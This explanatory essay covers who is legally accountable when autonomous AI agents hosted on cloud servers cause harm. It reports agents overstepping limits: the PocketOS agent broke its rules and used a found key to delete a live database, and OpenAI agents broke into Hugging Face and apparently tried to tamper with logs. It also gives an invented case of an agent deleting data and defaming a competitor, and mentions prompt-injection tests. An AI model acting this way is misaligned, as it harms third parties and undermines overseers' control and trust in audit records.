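# Who is accountable for an autonomous AI agent running on a cloud host

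## Hosted agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment method or a shell (a command line for controlling a computer). People can run an agent on a laptop, but one that has to work day and night more often runs on a server rented from a cloud company, which is then the host. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it instructions and access, and can change or stop it.

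When a hosted agent does damage, several parties have contributed, and perhaps none of them knew of the act beforehand. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who left it to his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another person's place. Axios notes that responsibility for such an act can be shared among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the firm that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Each party's share depends a good deal on whether it could see what was happening and whether it could have intervened.

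### What keeps an agent running

A language model receives text, returns text and stops. A program called the runtime turns it into an agent by repeating a loop: it requests the next action from the model, carries it out and sends back the result. Developers once had to build this loop themselves (Anthropic, *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, 2026), but they can now download one. Gruber and Hilgert's *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw, a popular open-source runtime, lets people without technical skills set up powerful agents. The model usually runs on another company's computers. The runtime reaches it over the internet with an API key, a secret string the company uses to identify and bill its customer.

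The runtime needs a machine that stays on. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week laboratory study, gave each of its OpenClaw agents a virtual machine (a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) at the host Fly.io, with 20 gigabytes of storage. *LivePI* (2026), a test of how agents handle malicious instructions planted in what they read, used a server rented from Amazon, a working mailbox and a cryptocurrency wallet from which the agent could send funds. Renting seems to be common outside laboratories too. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, a security firm's scan, found more than 17,500 vulnerable installations open to the internet, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting networks. The share of all agents hosted this way is probably lower, because such a scan misses agents on home computers behind a router.

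On that machine the agent also needs credentials and a memory, which OpenClaw keeps in ordinary files. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, notes that the keys and passwords are stored in plain text, and that the runtime loads two more files into the model at start-up, one describing the agent's personality and one holding what it has learned. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agent can rewrite these files, including its own operating instructions. The instructions in force on the day of an accident may therefore differ from the ones the operator wrote.

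Finally, timers can wake an agent without a human prompt. *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, gives the usual interval as 30 minutes with no limit on the time of day, which makes 48 wake-ups a day. Each time, the runtime sends the model a standing message telling it to read and follow the checklist file, and to reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needs attention. If the file is missing, the run still goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The replies don't go to any chat channel unless the operator picks one. The mechanism was still unreliable in February 2026, when Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often failed to run and that people started most of what their agents did.

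### Who can see and change what

The operator can see the most. Gruber and Hilgert found transcripts on the disk of an OpenClaw machine with the model's reasoning text and tool calls, along with credentials, memory files and the list of scheduled jobs. An operator can read or edit all of this, though they may never look at it. They can also swap the model, narrow the agent's permissions, or have OpenClaw hold risky actions until a person approves them.

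A host knows who pays for the account, how much computing power the machine uses and which addresses it connects to. The host can also cut the machine off. The agent's exchanges with the model are encrypted in transit, so the host does not ordinarily read them, although the agent's files are stored on the host's hardware.

Those exchanges end up with the model provider, the company that serves the model to the agent. It receives whatever the runtime sends to the model, which can include a client's documents and the draft of an email. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, though it exempts some approved customers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content by default, but its newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days' retention. A provider can also stop serving a customer,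 and an agent without a model stops working until someone, or the agent itself, finds another.

The model developer trained the model and so shaped how it handles vague instructions and chances to take shortcuts. The developer is often, but not always, also the provider. When an operator uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the retained data stays in Amazon's environment and not with Anthropic. The developer is even further removed when other companies run an open-weights model, which anyone can download. Kimi K2.5, one of the two models in the *Agents of Chaos* study, is open-weights, so its developer has no logs to check and no key to revoke when another company serves it.

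Runtime maintainers write the software that runs the agent. The OpenClaw Foundation maintains OpenClaw, and Nous Research maintains a rival, Hermes. Maintainers choose the defaults, such as the 30-minute timer, and publish fixes, but publishing the code doesn't give them access to the machines that run it.

A payment company sees who paid whom, how much and when, and can decline a charge. Its role is growing, as Stripe now offers a tool that lets agents add hosting and other services and manage the billing. If the agent holds a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key no financial company has, nobody can decline its payments.

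That leaves the third party, someone the agent harms who has no contract with the operator, the host or the model developer. This person sees little beyond the email or transaction that reaches them. They may not even know that software sent it, and the European think tank Interface points out in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that not knowing this can leave them unable to hold anyone to account.

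Nobody on this list sees everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem throughout the supply chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know what they want done but may not know how the models fail. The paper covers regulated businesses such as banks, which at least have compliance staff. A private person renting a server is likely to know less.

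### Three kinds of hosting

How much the host can see and change depends on what it sells.

| | Bare virtual machine | Managed agent service | Host that supplies the model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs and updates the runtime | Operator | Host | Host |
| Who supplies the model | A separate provider, under the operator's key | A separate provider, under the operator's key | Host |
| Where the full record of the agent's work sits | On the rented disk | On the rented disk and in the host's backups | On the host's servers, outside the agent's workspace |

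On a bare virtual machine, the operator manages everything above the operating system, so the runtime goes out of date unless the operator updates it. An agent with unrestricted shell access there can also delete its own transcripts of what it did.

Cloudways (2026), a service of the hosting company DigitalOcean, sells managed hosting for agents. It patches the runtime, may immediately suspend an agent that endangers the platform, and may switch off individual features when it suspects misuse. It also makes daily backups and keeps the latest for 14 days after a customer deletes the agent, which could matter to an investigator. Its terms say that traffic between the agent and the model is outside its "visibility and control". This fairly describes how the service works day to day, but Cloudways has an interest in not knowing what that traffic contains, and the same terms let it handle the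 customer's model key where running the service requires it.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic provides the model, the runtime and the sandbox (a sealed-off workspace where the agent runs commands). Customers can schedule runs and interrupt them. The service logs every model call, tool call and result outside the sandbox and keeps credentials in a separate vault. As the host, Anthropic has a nearly complete record of what the agent did, at least until the customer deletes the session.

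Buyers can also mix kinds of hosting. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers have been able to supply their own sandboxes since May 2026, and that in November the company began a private trial in which customers run the entire service in their own cloud or data centre, with a model from Anthropic or another provider. One company may then have written the runtime while another owns the machines and a third answers the model calls, so the label on a hosting product does not reliably show who held the logs.

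### What "accountable" can mean

"Accountable" has at least four senses, which can apply to different people when an agent is hosted. It can mean that someone caused the harm by act or neglect, knew of the danger and had the means to prevent it, owes compensation, or has to explain what happened and put it right.

An operator who wrote a careless instruction helped cause the result but may have been asleep when the agent acted on it. The host could perhaps have shut the agent down but had no reason to. British law on self-driving cars already separates payment from blame. An insurer compensates the injured person promptly and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident, as Interface describes.

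Explaining what happened is hard even with complete transcripts. An investigator has to establish what the agent did and what its user requested, knew or intended. Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same inputs need not produce the same traces twice, so running the agent again is weak evidence of what happened the first time. Asking the model for its reasons also settles little because, as Reed and colleagues caution, it will give a plausible explanation that need not be true.

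Liability law governs compensation for harm, and three of its terms come up often. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. It generally covers only the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and the injured person normally has to prove the failure. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so even a careful defendant may have to pay. Courts have traditionally reserved it for abnormally dangerous activities. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. Much of the current debate about AI companies is over whether negligence or strict liability should apply to them. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison some people draw between agents and employees carries over neatly, because an agent is less predictable than an employee.

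### An invented case: the freelance agent

The following case is invented, but all its components exist. An operator rents a virtual machine for $20 a month, installs an open-source runtime, supplies an API key for a commercial model, and gives the agent an email account and a self-custodied wallet containing $500. The host accepts payment from the wallet. The operator tells the agent to find freelance work and leaves the runtime's timers on.

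The agent finds a client who wants a customer database tidied, but it deletes the data. The command is in the transcript on the rented disk, where the operator could read it. The model provider received the same command as text but could not easily tell whether it was a mistake or a clean-up the client had ordered. The host noticed nothing, and any backups it keeps are of the operator's machine, not the client's. The client is not strictly a third party, because it made a deal with someone, presumably the operator.

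Next the agent emails 2,000 people, falsely claiming that a competing freelancer steals from customers. The competitor has no contract with anyone involved and knows only the email address the message came from. The draft passed through the model provider's computers, where a copy may remain for 30 days. The host sees only a burst of encrypted traffic to an email service.

Then the operator stops responding, and outsiders can't tell whether the operator is ill, bored or hiding. The competitor writes to the agent's address to demand a correction, and the agent, which still runs every half hour, may well reply. The host's rent still comes out of the wallet. Rent alone would use up the $500 in 25 months. A model bill paid from the same wallet would shorten that time, and fees from new clients would extend it.

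## Whether an agent's autonomy excuses the people behind it

The operator of the freelance agent never asked it to defame anyone. The model's developer had never heard of the competitor, and the host saw only encrypted traffic. If the competitor tracked down all three, each could truthfully say that the agent sent those emails without their knowledge.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general argument out of this kind of situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. He argued that even the people who make and run such a machine cannot fully predict what it will do. Holding them responsible is therefore unfair, and traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else. Applied to a hosted agent, the argument has four steps:

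1. A person is responsible for an event only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
2. The operator, the model developer and the host neither chose the agent's act nor foresaw it.
3. The agent did select the act, but it is not a legal person, so no court can fine it or send it to prison.
4. Therefore nobody answers for the act.

The first step does not hold in law where strict liability applies. It is harder to fault as a claim about blame, so most of the dispute is over the second and third steps.

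### Choices made before the act

The second step is most plausible if one looks only at the moment the agent acts. Days or weeks earlier, someone picked the model, wrote the instructions, gave the agent passwords and decided nobody would check its outgoing mail.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a key to the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, which were stored too close to the live data to survive. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, so in one sense nobody at the company chose the deletion. But people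 had left the key where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's platform let a single key delete a volume without confirmation.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) objects for the same reason to the phrase "went rogue" for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced exploits, made them less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, the agents were still pursuing the goal they had been given.

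Negligence also usually depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the particular event. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a comparison by Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti: a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending any of it. Nobody could have predicted that the freelance agent would accuse this competitor of theft, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with an email account and no reviewer will eventually send a stranger something false and damaging. Matthias's premise counts against the operator here, because a person who knows that a machine is unpredictable and still lets it write to 2,000 people has knowingly taken a risk.

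This reply works best against operators. The host of a bare virtual machine made no choice about the agent beyond accepting a customer, and a developer may know how often its model fails without knowing what anyone will connect it to. Some harm will also be of a kind that nobody foresaw, even with reasonable care. The injured person then gets no compensation under negligence law, as in any other accident where nobody was at fault. That leaves a gap, though a much narrower one than Matthias described.

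The third step is true, but the fourth does not follow from it. Autopilots and medical devices are not legal persons either, and courts deal with them by looking at the people and companies that design and use them. DeBardeleben accepts this but thinks a deterrent is missing. A human employee tempted by a shortcut knows they could lose their job for taking it. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty falls on the organisation, after the event. Liability can prevent harm only if the organisation responds to the threat in advance, for example by making sure that the process that proposes an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. DeBardeleben argues that giving agents something to lose might make matters worse, because they could then have a reason to hide defects or resist being shut down. His paper is about scientific computing centres, which have staff to build such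 checks. The operator of a $20 server probably does not, and may not have thought about liability at all.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the section has been in force since 1 January 2026.

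The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence, but discussed an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. California's ban on the defence may therefore change few verdicts, though it should save plaintiffs the cost of arguing against it.

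Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature then amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and may show that somebody else was at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

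If sued in California, the operator of the freelance agent could not argue that the agent acted on its own. The operator could argue that no reasonable person would expect defamation from an agent told to find work, or that the model developer deserves most of the blame. The argument about what a reasonable person would expect will often rest on the same evidence as the barred defense, which is how unpredictable the agent was, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

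The section covers a host only if the host developed, modified or used the AI, and the statute does not define those verbs. On a bare virtual machine, the natural reading is that the operator uses the agent and the host only rents out the machine. A managed agent service is harder to classify. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which could describe the model and the runtime together. If so, a host that installs and patches the runtime has arguably modified the system. When Anthropic hosts agents that run on its own model, it has also developed that model.

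The answer may not matter much for many hosts. The section removes a defence without creating a duty, so the host of a bare machine would rarely need to plead autonomy. It would instead argue that it owed the injured person no duty, which the section does not prevent.

### The English answer

Lawyers in England have reached a similar position without a new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately, drafted by a team of lawyers in consultation with academics and other experts. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the final version appeared on 7 July 2026. Courts can disagree with the statement because it is neither legislation nor a judgment.

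The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this meant an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. Matthias inferred a gap from similar facts, but the taskforce reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that existing contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) will govern most cases and is flexible enough for the new ones.

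An injured party cannot hold a company vicariously liable for an AI agent's actions, as they might for a careless employee's, because the agent is not a legal person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that vicarious liability needs a wrong by another person, and an AI tool is not a person. The injured party has to show that a human or a company was itself at fault, or find some other basis for liability.

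Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Pinsent Masons quote the taskforce as saying that the developer or deployer of an AI system is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses it, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. If courts extend the second exception to hosts, it could matter to them because they can switch a machine off.

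An injured party's own conduct can count too. A business that uses AI may have its damages reduced if it fails to step in when the first errors appear. This might affect the freelance agent's client if it had watched the database shrink and done nothing.

### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that an agent is a separate actor. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa quotes his promise to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

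The comparison fits some incidents better than others. The PocketOS agent stayed within the access it had but broke its written rules, so it was not simply following instructions. Audit trails are also only as reliable as their protection against tampering. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told a Senate subcommittee that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to interfere with logs, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

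Ferguson's record suggests that he would not hold every supplier responsible. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa summarises it, he argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer has an illegal purpose. In December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the agency withdrew its order against Rytr. That reasoning would usually protect an ordinary host from liability, but not the operator who gave the agent its instructions.

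None of this binds a court. Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers before anyone writes new laws, and Zweifel-Keegan cites press reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation's outcome would be better evidence than a speech of how far those powers reach.

### Crimes that require intent

Because an agent is not a person, a court in a civil case looks to the people around it, but in a criminal case everyone can escape liability. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. When an agent breaks into a computer unprompted, there is a wrongful act, but perhaps no human had the guilty state of mind. AB 316 does not help prosecutors, because it concerns civil actions.

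The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Prosecutors probably could not prove this about the man in Australia whose agent allegedly broke into his gym's booking software, if he lived in the United States and had only asked for a place in the class. But someone who tells an agent to break in has the required intent, even if the agent chooses the method.

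In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed intrusions by their models. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Kiran Raj, another former department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins. Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company even if the agent had acted intentionally.

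Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." This is hard to answer as a moral point, but Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm's testimony was mainly about how poorly the hacking laws fit agents. The substitution shows why, since it adds a person whose intent a court can attribute to the company. An American company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits at work on that basis, but an agent's act involves no such person.

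Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had no idea they might, but that no company could say so after the third or fourth incident. This is persuasive as an argument about recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It fits the CFAA less well, since knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer now. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. It is unclear whether it would use them. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes.

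Older cases collected by Just Security suggest how a charge based on recklessness might go. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, a car with a fuel-tank flaw that executives allegedly knew about, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder and manslaughter after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents involving the dogs. After appeals over the murder verdict, the state's supreme court held that a murder conviction required her to have been aware that her conduct endangered another person's life.

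An operator who leaves an agent running with the same access after it has broken into a system is in a position somewhat like Knoller's, though most agents do not endanger lives. Not looking is also unreliable protection, because courts can treat wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the facts, as knowledge. This rule could apply to an operator who stops reading the agent's transcripts for fear of what is in them, but probably not to one who never got round to reading them.

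These routes still leave some acts uncovered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable". Ohm has urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes a Senate bill that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents.

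A host is harder to convict than an operator. Just Security notes that an accomplice must generally intend the crime to succeed, not just know about it. The officers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, were convicted after staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A host that rents identical servers to everyone is much more like FedEx, though it would be more like Backpage if it helped customers' agents avoid detection.

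## The operator's liability

An injured person will usually sue the operator first, if they can identify the operator. The operator switched the agent on, gave it its passwords, stood to gain from its work and could have stopped it, and no other party fits that whole description. The claim can rest on authority (the operator allowed the act), on a contract or on carelessness.

### Authority and ratification

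Agency law applies when one party, the principal, has another, the agent, act on its behalf. An agent in this legal sense is a human being or a company. American courts often draw the rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask, much as they do in agency law, whether whoever deployed an AI agent had authorised what it did.

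An agent has actual authority when the principal has told it that it may act. With software, a command, a setting or a permission toggle can show that the operator gave permission. Authority can also be implied, for instance when an operator has repeatedly let the agent do a kind of task without stepping in. The freelance agent had express authority to find work and probably implied authority to agree on a price, since it is hard to get work without quoting one.

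Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act, because of something the principal said or did. A business that puts an agent on its own website gives visitors good reason to believe that the agent may act for the business. The freelance agent's client has a weaker case, because the client saw only emails that the agent wrote, and an agent can't create authority by claiming to have it. The client would have to point to something the operator did, such as opening the email account in their own name.

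Ratification is approval after the event. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the operator finds that the agent took a job it had been told to refuse, and keeps the fee, the operator has probably ratified the deal. An operator who never reads the transcripts may not have ratified anything, so the rule can reward inattention.

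Agency law fits software imperfectly because an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, which a program cannot give. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An outsider can often sue a human agent who exceeds their authority, but has nobody else to sue if a court finds that an AI agent lacked authority. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, which sells employers AI tools for screening applicants, was the employers' agent. Unlike an AI agent, however, Workday is a company that can pay damages.

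### Contracts that an agent makes

The Uniform Law Commission published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and nearly every US state has adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The operator of the freelance agent therefore can't escape the client's contract by proving that they didn't know what the agent was doing.

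Section 14 removes only that objection. The client must still show that the deal is attributable to the operator, which is easy if the operator told the agent to find work and harder if the agent signed up for something unrelated. The drafters mostly had in mind software that follows preset programming. In their commentary, they foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared. If an agent offers a month's work for $5, the ordinary law of mistake may release the operator from the deal, provided the client knew or should have known that the price was an error.

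Agents also accept other people's terms. Frankfurt Kurnit asks whether a consumer has had notice of a website's terms, or agreed to them, when only their agent saw the page, and no court has settled the question.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot. It reasoned that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot. The case is often cited as a precedent for holding companies to what their agents promise, but the tribunal decided it as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it, and not as breach of contract. It was also a small claim about a chatbot on the company's own site, so it gives limited guidance on an agent that negotiates with strangers by email.

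### Reasonable care after launch

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that American law has no overarching duty of care for people who deploy AI. A duty arises from a risk of physical harm or from a relationship such as that between doctor and patient. Courts also sometimes refuse compensation for purely economic loss, which seriously limits claims against operators because a hosted agent is far more likely to cost someone money than to injure them.

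Where a duty does exist, Herbosch would ask whether the operator could reasonably rely on this agent for this job. That means choosing a suitable agent and then supervising it. How much supervision is enough depends partly on its cost. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

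B < P × L

If an agent has a one in 200 chance of destroying data worth $20,000, the expected loss is $100, so an operator who skips a $10 backup is negligent. The formula also limits the operator's duty. The operator need not check every command by hand if doing so would cost $500 and prevent only that loss.

The formula doesn't list the precautions an operator could take, but Singapore's framework for AI agents does so in detail. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and includes feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for organisations, not law, and says that those who deploy agents remain accountable for them. Courts in any country could still consult it as evidence of what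 careful operators do.

The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Access controls should enforce those limits where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt. It also recommends requiring a person's approval before irreversible acts such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. The freelance agent could do all of these without anyone's approval.

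Requiring human approval for every action doesn't work either, because people who get constant requests stop reading them. In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of oversight. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

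The framework also calls for a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and advises against leaving OpenClaw agents unsupervised for long periods. How quickly an operator must react surely depends on the harm. Nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so only tighter permissions or a separate backup would have helped. But if an agent sends 2,000 emails over several hours, an operator who looks at their phone could stop it halfway. With OpenClaw's default timer, an agent runs 16 times while its operator sleeps for eight hours.

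Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise, so oversight that is considered reasonable today may later count as negligent. A claimant must also prove causation. Herbosch notes that this can be difficult because a human doing the same job might have made the same mistake, though the claimant only has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. An operator who kept no logs will find it harder to show they were careful.

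### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act calls an operator a deployer and excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who runs an agent to earn fees would probably not qualify for that exclusion, even as a hobbyist.

The Act's main duties for deployers, in Article 26, apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and retain the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December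 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, whatever the system's risk level. An agent that tidies databases is probably not high-risk, so its operator would have few other duties under the Act even after 2027. The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, so an injured person would still need a claim under national law, although a breach of the Act might help to prove carelessness.

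### Agents that disobey or are deceived

Suppose the operator had told the freelance agent never to delete anything. The deletion would then fall outside the agent's actual authority, but the instruction could hurt the operator in a negligence case. It would show that the operator foresaw a deletion and relied on a prompt to prevent it, while leaving the agent able to delete.

A stranger might email the agent, pretend to be the operator and obtain a client's files. The stranger cannot hold the operator to any bargain struck this way, because apparent authority protects only people who reasonably believe in it. The client has a stronger claim against the operator. The operator might argue that the stranger's wrongdoing broke the causal link, but Herbosch thinks this argument will rarely matter. Under the theory of enabling torts, which has its critics, carelessness that makes another person's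 wrong possible can itself be a wrong. Agents' vulnerability to such tricks is also well known. *LivePI* tested agents for it, and according to the Singapore framework, contact with outside systems makes an agent more vulnerable to planted instructions. An operator who connects an agent to a public mailbox would struggle to argue that the trick was unforeseeable.

### Operators who cannot pay

Herbosch would expect more care from operators who understand their agent's limits, so a hobbyist who followed an online tutorial might owe less care than a bank. Inexperience probably won't excuse much, though, since courts usually hold beginners, such as learner drivers, to the ordinary standard.

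The larger problem is collecting the money. A $20,000 judgment is worth little against a person with no savings, even one who is clearly at fault. States require drivers to carry insurance for the same reason, and Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance for some uses of AI, though mainly to spread the cost of technologies that benefit everyone. The operator of a $20 server has probably never been asked for proof of insurance. Claimants will therefore look for a richer defendant, even one with a weaker connection to the harm.

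### Whose permission counts: Amazon v. Perplexity

Operators sometimes let an agent use a site whose owner doesn't want it there. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's logged-in account. The assistant didn't identify itself, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The judge reasoned that the assistant had the customer's permission but not Amazon's.

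The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The court held that "whoever" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act means a person. Because the assistant is a tool, the court reasoned, the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

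The ruling favors Perplexity but could cause legal trouble for its users. In a comment appended to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against those users. The judges cited concern about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability as a reason to read the statute narrowly. But they decided only who accessed the site, not whether that person needed Amazon's permission as well as their own account.

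Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important ruling under the hacking statute, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

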